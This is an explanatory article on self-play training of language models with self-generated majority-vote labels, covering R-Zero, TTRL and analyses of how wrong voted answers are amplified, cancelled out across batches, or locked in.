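# Self-generated answer labels in self-play: how errors reinforce themselves and what limits them

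## How can a model train on questions and answers it made up itself?

In self-play with self-generated labels, a large language model writes its own practice questions and is trained to match answers that it also generates. The term self-play comes from game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. The rules of Go determine who has won, but an algebra problem that a model has just invented has no answer key, so the model also has to produce the answer that is treated as correct.

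Researchers accept that weakness because the usual alternative requires large, expensive collections of solved problems. Developers normally improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, a program compares the model's answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, argue that high-quality human data is running out and find that existing self-play studies cluster in "verifiable" domains such as code and mathematics. In mathematics, a program can easily verify that two final answers match, but if nobody has solved the problem before, a match does not show that either answer is correct.

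### The proposer, the solver and the reward

In a self-play loop, a proposer writes questions, and a solver answers them and learns from the result. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, questioner or conjecturer, and the solver a reasoner. The two may be separate copies of one pretrained model or a single model with two different prompts. The label is the answer the loop uses to grade a response, whether or not that answer is true. A pseudo-label is a label the model produces itself, without relying on a person, program or reference text.

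Grading produces a reward, a number attached to each response. In most of these loops it is 1 if the response's final answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. A training algorithm then turns rewards into changes to the model, and the usual choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question GRPO draws a group of responses, takes the average reward of the group, and gives each response an advantage:

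advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, describes the advantage as a measure of how good a response is relative to average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose two responses out of eight match the label. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two matching responses get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift away from its earlier version. None of these steps checks whether the label is correct.

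### R-Zero, phase by phase

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known loops of this kind. The loop starts with two copies of one base model, one for each role. The base model can be a small one such as Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Each iteration then has three phases.

In the first phase, the proposer learns while the solver stays frozen. A fixed prompt asks the proposer for a new competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times. The label is chosen by majority vote, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, and p is the share of the ten responses that match it. Huang and colleagues call p the solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures how often the solver gives its most common answer, which equals accuracy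 only when that answer is correct.

The proposer's reward depends on p:

proposer reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The reward is highest, at 1, when half the responses match the label (p = 0.5). It falls to 0.6 at p = 0.3 or p = 0.7, and to 0 when all ten responses agree. If all ten answers are different, p is 0.1 and the reward is still 0.2. A reward of this shape is a frontier reward, since it favours questions on which the solver matches the label only some of the time.

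The solver earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the current solver and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant of the training objective. The numerator is the variance of the reward, which is largest at p = 1/2, so by this argument the solver has the most to learn from questions at that point. But the variance doesn't depend on what the reward is for. If the solver is rewarded for matching the vote, the "optimal" solver is one that reproduces the votes.

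If this were the only reward, the proposer could keep repeating one good question. R-Zero therefore subtracts a repetition penalty. It groups similar questions in a batch using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, and each question's penalty is the fraction of the batch in its cluster. For example, a question in a cluster of 20 from a batch of 100 loses 0.2. The total reward cannot fall below zero, and a question in the wrong output format gets zero.

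The second phase builds the training set. The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. R-Zero keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the ten answers match the label. Huang and colleagues use this filter because it removes questions that are too easy or too hard, and because very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the label unreliable. The filter can remove questions with widely scattered answers, but a question whose label wins five of the ten votes passes whether or not that label is correct.

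In the third phase, the solver trains on the questions that remain. It produces five responses to each question, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it is identical to the stored label and 0 otherwise. GRPO uses these rewards to update the solver. After 15 update steps, the process returns to the first phase, where the proposer has to find questions that split the improved solver's votes.

### One question worked through

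Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, 10 three times, and something else twice. The label is 12 and p is 5/10. The proposer's reward, before any repetition penalty, is 1 − 2|0.5 − 0.5| = 1, the highest possible. Five answers match the label, which is within the band from 3 to 7, so the question enters the training set. If the solver's responses split in the same proportions in the third phase, each 12 gets a reward of 1 and every other response gets 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for every 12 and −1 for every other response.

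If the true answer is 10, the votes and all the numbers don't change. The last column of the table shows the values that an answer key would have produced.

| | Vote label, truth is 12 | Vote label, truth is 10 | Answer key, truth is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Share matching the label (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Proposer reward before penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Passes the filter | yes | yes | yes |
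| Solver reward for answering 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solver reward for answering 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of a 12 | +1 | +1 | −0.65 |
| Advantage of a 10 | −1 | −1 | +1.53 |

With the vote label, the update makes the answer 12 more likely and the three correct responses less likely. Each rewarded response is a case of false agreement, meaning that it matches the label but both are wrong. The proposer also gets the maximum reward for the question, which encourages similar questions.

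### Where the label comes from

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also labels questions by vote, as R-Zero does, but its design is simpler. A single model acts as both proposer and solver, and its only input is a prompt that names a topic, such as word problems with linear equations. On arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each question four times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. The proposer earns a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree (too easy) or all four differ (too hard).

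A printed sample from Chen and colleagues shows how a vote can let a wrong answer through. At training step 20, the proposer writes 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculates that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, keeps only the integer part, and answers 235, but the correct value is about 235.69. If most of the samples truncate in the same way, 235 becomes the label and a response that keeps the decimals gets no reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk: when a model keeps converging on the same wrong answer, nothing inside the loop corrects it. By contrast, in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the proposer writes a program and an input, and the environment runs the program and uses the output as the label, so the solver's answers don't affect it. *Absolute Zero* (2025) also has the model propose and solve coding tasks, and uses a code executor to check them.

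A loop can also use the proposer's draft answer as the label. Chen and colleagues considered this for arithmetic and rejected it, because both roles start from the same pretrained model and they had no reason to trust the proposer's answer more than the solver's. For programming they do rely on the proposer, because they consider checking a program easier than writing one. The proposer writes each problem together with five unit tests (inputs paired with expected outputs), and the solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes. A computer runs the solver's program, but the model wrote the expected outputs, so a mistake in a test becomes a mistake in the label.

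PasoDoble, the system in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tries to give the proposer an advantage over the solver by showing it a passage from a large collection of mathematical text. The proposer drafts a question and an answer from the passage, and the solver, which does not see the passage, earns 1 for matching the drafted answer. To check the drafted answers, the researchers sampled 100 question-answer pairs from each of several checkpoints of a Qwen3-1.7B run and compared the answers with those of GPT-5 Mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. At the start 50% matched, and after 200 steps about 59% did. PasoDoble trains the solver only on questions where more than 20% but fewer than all of its attempts match the drafted answer, and in that group 73% matched GPT-5 Mini. Checking one copy of the model against another therefore improved the labels, but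 roughly one in four still disagreed with GPT-5 Mini.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded responses by coin flip instead of by whether they matched the drafted answer, while still giving zero to responses in the wrong format. The solver's average over six mathematics benchmarks was 24.6 before reinforcement learning, 32.2 after training with the coin flip, and 38.3 after training with the drafted answers. The content of the labels therefore accounted for about 6 of the 14 points gained, and the solver gained the rest even when the labels carried no information.

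Even with the passage, PasoDoble's model still composes the answer, so the label is not a document label in the full sense. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPICE's label as an answer extracted directly from the source document. Proposer-written answers are still in use, however. In *Dr. Free* (2026), a loop for models that answer questions by searching, every question-answer pair available to the solver comes from the proposer.

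The remaining option is to have a model judge each finished response to a question without a stored answer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes self-rewarding language models as judging their own outputs and using the verdicts as training data. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for example, the model being trained, a Qwen3 model with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, writes four answers to each question. A judge from the same family scores them without a reference answer and accepts those that score 0.5 or more. Training then pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and shifts the model towards the accepted one. Unlike a vote, which compares only final answers, a judge reads the whole response, including whatever makes a wrong answer sound right. A unit test with a known correct output would give a program the same result however well the accompanying explanation read.

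### Early gains

A model can still improve by training on its own questions and answers. Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven mathematics benchmarks with known answers, so the scores measure accuracy rather than agreement among the model's own answers. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.58 before training, 48.06 after one iteration and 49.07 after three, a gain of 6.49 points. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.18 to 54.69. OctoThinker-3B and OctoThinker-8B, which come from a different model family, gained between 2 and 3 points each. Results also varied by benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 68.2 to 79.6 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but slipped from 6.15 to 4.27 on the very hard AIME 2025.

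Some of the improvement carried over to subjects the proposer never wrote about. The abstract reports a 7.54-point rise in "general-domain" reasoning for the same model, but mathematics makes up a quarter of that average. The three non-mathematical benchmarks alone rose by 7.9 points, which supports the claim.

A control run helps show where the gain came from. Huang and colleagues also trained a solver on questions from a proposer with no training of its own, and it scored 44.36. The fair comparison is with the first iteration of the full loop, which scored 48.06. Practice on self-made questions with voted labels added about 1.8 points, and teaching the proposer which questions to write added another 3.7. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the first-iteration score to 45.76. Removing the filter lowered it only to 47.35, but the average on general reasoning fell by more than 6 points.

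Yu, Liang and colleagues, whose team shares several members with R-Zero's, later ran the method again on Qwen3-4B-Base and measured a rise from 41.9 to 48.2 across nine benchmarks. The overall gain is similar, but about 2 of the 6.3 points come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The untrained model scored 72.6 on GSM8K in their tests, while the R-Zero paper reports 87.8 for the same untrained model. This gap before any training suggests that part of the apparent progress comes from how the base model was tested. R-Zero's scores also fall when training continues past the third iteration.

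*Self-Questioning Language Models* also reports gains. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. On programming, with tests that the proposer wrote, a related model rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. These are the best test scores reached within 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so they are slightly inflated. Training the proposer made little difference, since the solver still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations with a proposer that never changed. This is somewhat at odds with R-Zero's control, though a narrow topic such as three-digit arithmetic probably leaves a proposer less room to improve.

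Chen and colleagues also trained the solver with a reward that checked only whether the answer was in the requested format. The solver then reached 82.6% on multiplication, far short of its score with the vote. On linear equations it reached 55.3%, which accounts for 11 points of the 16-point gain.

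## Why can a model improve by learning from its own votes?

R-Zero and similar loops raised scores on benchmarks with known answers, although the labels came from the models' own votes. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, partly explains this. It concerns people who vote independently on a question with two possible answers. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101.

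A model that answers one question many times resembles such a jury, since each sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Whether voting helps depends on the model's chance of being right on that particular question. Suppose a model is 60% accurate overall. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, voting helps on all of them. But if it always gets six questions in ten right and the other four wrong, the vote also scores 60%, no matter how many samples are counted.

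Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a voted label into two parts. The first part arises because the vote in a small sample may not pick the model's most probable answer. With two possible answers, the chance of this is at most e^(−2m(q − 1/2)²), where m is the number of samples and q is the chance that a single sample is correct, so it falls quickly as m grows. The second part arises when the model's most probable answer is false, and more samples then make the vote more likely to pick that false answer. When they compared 16, 32 and 64 samples per question on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, larger samples gave steadier labels and smoother training.

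Voting can tolerate more wrong samples on math problems than on questions with only two possible answers, because the wrong samples can be split among many answers. The correct answer must still be the most common, but it doesn't need a majority. It wins with 30% of the samples if no wrong answer gets more than 20%.

### A gain that goes beyond the vote

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voted labels without a proposer. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on a benchmark's questions without showing it the answers. Each label comes from a vote over 64 responses, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, which consists of hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained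 less, rising from 26.8% to 35.0% on average over four benchmarks.

A model could gain a lot just by learning to give its majority answer on the first try. But in TTRL, the majority answers also became more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that the 64-sample majority of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 went from 66.4% correct to 85.2%. If the model had only learned to reproduce its original majority answers, that figure would have stayed at 66.4%. After training, even single responses were correct more often than the original majority answers had been.

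Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the gain to what they call a "Lucky Hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have produced. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the responses. So even when a label was wrong, most wrong responses differed from it and correctly got a reward of 0.

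The 92% reward accuracy makes the labels look better than they are. Suppose that 5 of 32 responses match a wrong label, 26 give other wrong answers and one is correct. Then 26 of the 32 rewards are right, or 81%. But all five positive rewards go to a wrong answer, and GRPO gives each of those responses an advantage of about +2.3, against −0.4 for all the others, including the correct one. Correctly giving wrong answers a reward of zero discourages some of them, but it can't explain how the model finds more right ones.

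Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, which would be strange if the score measured only mathematical skill. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its responses averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%. The untrained model seems often to have failed to stop and state an answer, and any reward that requires a readable answer would help correct this. Chen and colleagues also got gains from a format-only reward, which supports this explanation.

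A model trained on its own votes can also improve on questions it hasn't practised. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with voted labels on three collections of problems and tested it on recent competitions that were not in the training data. Voted labels worked about as well as true ones on two of the collections. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, training with voted labels reached 75% of the final performance achieved with true labels. Peak accuracy was roughly double the model's accuracy before this training in all three cases, although long training on DAPO later reversed the gain.

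### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, whose team overlaps with TTRL's, explain the early gains as sharpening: training concentrates the model's probability on answers it already prefers. Their argument starts with a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer. Training tries to maximize the average reward, which is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before the step. The best solution multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

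new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. If p starts at 0.40, it rises to 0.64 after one such step, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. A real update moves p in the same direction, but not as far. He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 and that the remaining probability, 1 − p, eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The model therefore ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, whether or not it is true, because the formula has no term for correctness.

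The proof assumes that each step raises p by a meaningful amount, which is an ordinary condition for this kind of training. It also assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout, which is a much stronger requirement because it excludes any question on which training changes that answer. The theorem includes a KL penalty that He and colleagues leave out of their default training runs, so their experiments are better evidence than the proof for how those runs behave.

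In one experiment, a model was trained separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answers had between 98.5% and 99.8%.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, again one at a time. The reward was based on the model's confidence in its response instead of a vote, with confidence measured as the average log-probability of the tokens. On 22 of the problems, training didn't change whether the model's top answer was correct. On two others the top answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong.

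Sharpening raises accuracy when the model's preferred answer is usually the true one. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the model's most common answer is correct, but the model gives it only half the time. On the other 40, the most common answer is wrong, and the model gives the correct one 20% of the time. Average accuracy is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 60%. The model gains 22 points even though its most common answer to each question stays the same, and it never answers the other 40 questions correctly anymore. If the most common answer were correct on only 40 questions, accuracy would rise from 32% to 40%, and the model would always get the other 60 wrong.

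Sharpening one question at a time can't raise accuracy above that of the original majority vote, but TTRL went well past that limit. He and colleagues also found effects that this kind of sharpening can't produce. They picked six problems on which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained the model on each one alone. In every case, the same two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Both had also changed when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the correct answers. Training on a wrong answer to a different problem was still enough to sharpen the model towards them.

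A harsher test used 32 DAPO problems on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the voted labels was correct, but training on them had improved the model's accuracy on two separate competition benchmarks.

### Many questions in one update

Wilson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on R-Zero, argue that the individual question is the wrong unit to study. A model uses the same parameters to answer every question, and each training step combines the gradients from many questions into a single change to those parameters. A question's gradient is the direction in which its rewards would push the parameters. In their training runs, each step covers 256 mathematics problems with 16 responses each.

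A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own question. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along one question's gradient changed the answers to that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question for two Qwen3 models, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in batches of 64. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update based on votes still made correct responses more likely on 82% of these questions.

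They then compared the update based on votes with the one true labels would produce from the same responses. They measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Even two updates based on true labels are only partly similar when they come from different questions, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. The vote-based and true-label updates were about as similar as that. After correcting for the random selection of questions in each batch, they estimated cosines between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error, since a true cosine can't exceed 1, and every confidence interval included 1.

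To see how wrong labels can leave the direction intact, split the vote-based update into two pieces:

vote update = (1 − s) × true update + E

Here s is the shrinkage, the part of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. E is the misdirection, a push at right angles to the true update. If R is the length of E divided by the length of the true update, then

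cosine = (1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + R²)

Only misdirection can change the update's direction, and its size depends on how the errors from different questions add up. Suppose that B error vectors have a typical length L and an average alignment ρ, which is roughly the average cosine between pairs of them. The squared length of their sum is B × L² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ). If ρ is zero, the vectors partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of B. If ρ is even slightly positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to B.

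Vote-based and true-label updates differ only on questions with a wrong majority. Call the share of such questions ε, so that a batch of B questions produces εB errors. Applying the formula to the errors and to the true gradients, and dividing one result by the other, gives Wilson and colleagues' Proposition 2:

R² = ε × (Lₑ² / Lₜ²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρₜ)

The subscript e marks the errors and t the true gradients. As an example, assume that 30% of 256 questions have wrong labels, that errors and true gradients have the same typical length, and that there is no shrinkage. Assume also that the true gradients have an alignment of 0.022, which Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base for questions with a correct majority. The denominator is then 1 + 255 × 0.022 = 6.61. If the errors have no alignment, R² is 0.3 / 6.61, or about 0.045, and the cosine is about 0.98. If the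 errors instead have an alignment of 0.045, the numerator is multiplied by 1 + 75.8 × 0.045 = 4.41, R² rises to 0.20, and the cosine falls to about 0.91.

| | Errors unaligned | Error alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| R² with 256 questions | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| Cosine with 256 questions | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Cosine with 2,560 questions | 0.997 | 0.92 |

A batch ten times larger almost eliminates the effect of unaligned errors but barely helps with aligned ones. With unlimited questions, R would settle at 0.3 × √(0.045 / 0.022), or about 0.43, and the cosine would not exceed 0.92.

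On Qwen3-4B-Base, the real vote errors had an alignment of only 0.0002 to 0.0004, about what Wilson and colleagues got by assigning rewards at random. This makes intuitive sense, because answering 12 instead of 10 on one problem has little in common with choosing the wrong triangle on another.

These measurements leave out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, since true labels give no gradient there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, with an interval that included 1, but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Voting can reward a popular wrong answer even when no response is correct, which makes each update noisier.

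### Random errors and shared errors

If the alignment of errors matters more than their number, randomly corrupted labels should do little harm. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips independently with probability f, the expected reward becomes (1 − 2f) times the original, plus f. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant f, so with no further scaling the expected update is (1 − 2f) times the true one. At f = 0.3, the expected update has the same direction and 40% of its original size.

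Wilson and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting true labels in two ways. They either flipped some rewards at random or flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Share of rewards flipped (approx.) | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
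| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 30% of the rewards flipped by length, the update pointed slightly away from the true one. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the same responses and had a corrected cosine of 0.997. When a randomly chosen response supplied the label instead, 18.9% of the rewards were wrong and the cosine was 0.961. This cosine is lower than with 20% random flips because choosing the label this way favours common answers on every question. The table can't be compared directly with the worked example, because its percentages are measured over responses, whereas ε in Proposition 2 is measured over questions.

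A length rule is artificial, but models have habits that could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues' solver, for example, had a habit of dropping decimals. In a batch full of division problems, such a habit could produce wrong labels for many questions, all rewarding the same mistake.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two explanations differ on whether training can turn a wrong majority into a right one. The sharpening theorem assumes that the majority never changes, while in Wilson and colleagues' explanation, training on other questions can change it. Wilson and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on voted labels for 20 steps and then examining 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was correct on 13 of those (20%), whereas sampling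 luck alone would change about 7%. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong. Wang and colleagues, who trained on MATH-500 itself, also found that after training, two models solved some problems their original majorities had missed, though the models also lost a few they had previously solved.

The assumption of a fixed majority fails in ordinary training, but the sharpening experiments remain valid for their own conditions. He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time when they tracked individual answers, so no other questions could outweigh a wrong label. In a batch of 8, Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own gradient still caused between 3% and 30% of the change in its output, depending on the model. Sharpening describes a vote's effect on its own question, to which the batch explanation adds the effects of hundreds of different questions that update the same parameters.

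Both effects show up in the scores. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of training with votes raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the 64-sample majority rose by only 2.6 points with votes, from 74.7% to about 77%, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Voting therefore produced about nine tenths of the gain that true labels did in single responses, but only about a quarter in majorities. The model mostly learned from its votes to give its preferred answer more reliably, which fits the sharpening explanation.

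TTRL's 18.8-point rise in majority accuracy is therefore only partly explained. Learning across questions can raise majority accuracy, but Wilson and colleagues measured a much smaller effect on the same benchmark. TTRL used a different model, whose majority vote was less accurate at the start, and trained it on the benchmark's own questions over ten passes. Better-formatted answers may also have contributed, since a response without a readable answer can't add a vote for the right one.

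### Limits of the batch explanation

A cosine of 1 describes one update from one version of the model, so two long training runs can still end in different places. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, after 20 steps the majority answer was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 with true labels and 77.2% with votes. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, which may come from small errors that build up over training. Across nine training steps, the vote errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for true gradients but clearly above the 0.001 for random rewards. Their sum grew slightly faster than a random walk would.

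The training runs also cover only one model and at most 26 steps. In the voting run, the model's outputs become much more random after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues did not analyse this period beyond taking measurements at step 20. In longer runs by He and colleagues, the early gains from votes were eventually followed by collapse.

The age of the labels also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the current responses with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were right almost as often as fresh votes (33% of questions against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. R-Zero fixes its labels before each round of solver training, so it probably loses some of the signal this way.

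For self-play, the largest gap in the evidence concerns the source of the questions. Wilson and colleagues used a collection of about 29,000 human-written mathematics problems, so each batch mixed many topics and many possible mistakes. A proposer may instead concentrate on a few types of question. If the solver makes the same mistake throughout one of those types, its errors will push training in the same direction, and adding more similar questions to the batch won't cancel them.

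## How does a wrong majority answer become permanent?

A proposer can add its own errors by writing bad questions. With a fixed set of human-written questions, the model generates only the labels, so it is easier to see how a wrong answer with a small lead in the vote can become a question's permanent label.

### One question, vote by vote

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.45, the right answer with probability 0.40, and many other answers with a combined probability of 0.15. The model answers eight times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label, with a coin flip to break ties. If none of the other answers ever wins, the wrong answer becomes the label about 56% of the time and the right answer the other 44%.

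Suppose the wrong answer wins the vote with four of eight responses, while three give the right answer and one gives something else. The four winning responses earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0, so the group average is 0.5. The update then changes each answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. In the simplest version of the algorithm, which subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the wrong answer's logit rises by 4/8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 times the step size. The right answer's logit falls by 3/8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19 times the step size. The table compares the result for a step size of 1 with the result if the right answer had won by 4 to 3.

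| | Before training | Wrong answer won 4–3 | Right answer won 4–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the wrong answer wins the next vote | 56% | 76% | 34% |

One sample out of eight determined which column the model ended up in. The step size of 1 is about ten times the typical value in the experiments described below. In those experiments a lead takes many votes to build up, but each vote still makes the winning answer more likely to win the next one.

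On average, updates favour whichever answer is ahead. A 4–3 win for the wrong answer moves the two logits apart by as much as a 4–3 loss brings them together, but the win is 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 times as likely. A 6–1 win is 1.8 times as likely as a 6–1 loss. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) use this kind of pairing in *The Race Is Decided Early!* to prove that the most likely answer gains on every other answer on average, provided that each answer has its own logit and each vote has at least three samples. With only two samples, the responses either agree, which produces no update, or tie, in which case the label is chosen at random.

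Little keeps correct responses from disappearing once they are rare. If seven of eight responses give the same wrong answer, GRPO assigns each of them an advantage of about +0.4 and the one correct response about −2.6. If all eight give that wrong answer, the question no longer produces any update of its own.

### The lock-in law

Hwang and colleagues calculate how likely each answer is to win such a race. They measure the lead as the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading probabilities, which is ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.118 in the example. Each vote changes this gap by a random amount, plus an average push in the leader's favour that grows with the gap. The random changes dominate near a tie, when the push is tiny, but the push outweighs them once one answer has a clear lead. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs with ten possible answers, the leader changed for the last time long before the typical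 run locked in.

For small steps, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ(ζ₀ / (σ̄ √η))

Here ζ₀ is the starting gap, η is the step size, and Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The constant σ̄ combines the noise from all the votes, and early votes contribute most because training has longer to amplify them. If more than two answers start tied, each gets its own independent normal noise, and the one with the highest total wins.

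With two possible answers and eight samples per vote, σ̄ is about 0.49. Ignoring the 15% of other answers, the right answer in the example would win about 22% of the time with a step size of 0.1, 5% with 0.02, and less than 1% with 0.01. With smaller steps, the outcome depends on more votes, so luck matters less and the answer that is more common at the start wins more often. This helps when that answer is right, but in this example it leaves almost no chance that training will settle on the right answer.

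This version of the law gives every answer its own logit. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all the logits, so lowering a third answer's logit also moves those of the two leaders, and it may move one more than the other. The trailing answers lose ground during the race, and a leader that shares more with them goes down with them. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. They predict it from the model's kernel, a table that records how far a push on each answer's logit moves every other logit, which they can measure before training starts. Spillover adds a shift B to the starting gap:

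P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ((ζ₀ + B) / (σ̄ √η))

If B were −0.2 in the example and the noise stayed the same, the effective gap would be about −0.08. With a step size of 0.1, the right answer would then win about 70% of the time, despite starting behind. The noise shrinks as the steps get smaller but B does not, so at very small steps the winner depends almost entirely on the starting gap and the spillover, neither of which depends on which answer is true.

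### Testing the law on multiple-choice questions

Hwang and colleagues tested their predictions on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. For each of three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct), they chose 500 questions with ten options each. For the smaller Qwen model, the most likely answer was wrong and the second most likely was right on 113 of the 500. Each run trained the model on a single question, with the majority vote as the label, until one letter reached a probability of 95%, a point the researchers call lock-in.

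Before any training, the researchers simulated each run's votes using the kernel measured at the start and recorded a probability for the predicted winner. They scored these predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The simulation's score was better than that of a statistical model they had fitted to the actual outcomes, by 0.057 to 0.084 depending on the setting.

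The formula predicted outcomes almost as well as the simulation when it included the spillover term B, and much worse without it. On runs that the two leading answers were expected to dominate, the Brier score for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.146 with spillover and 0.243 without. For Llama-3.2-1B the scores were 0.141 and 0.269, so leaving out spillover was worse than predicting 50% every time. The predictions rank runs well, but the probabilities were too extreme for the two small models and too close to 50% for the 7B model. The formula also fails when a third answer competes with the two leading ones, although a check before training identifies most of those cases.

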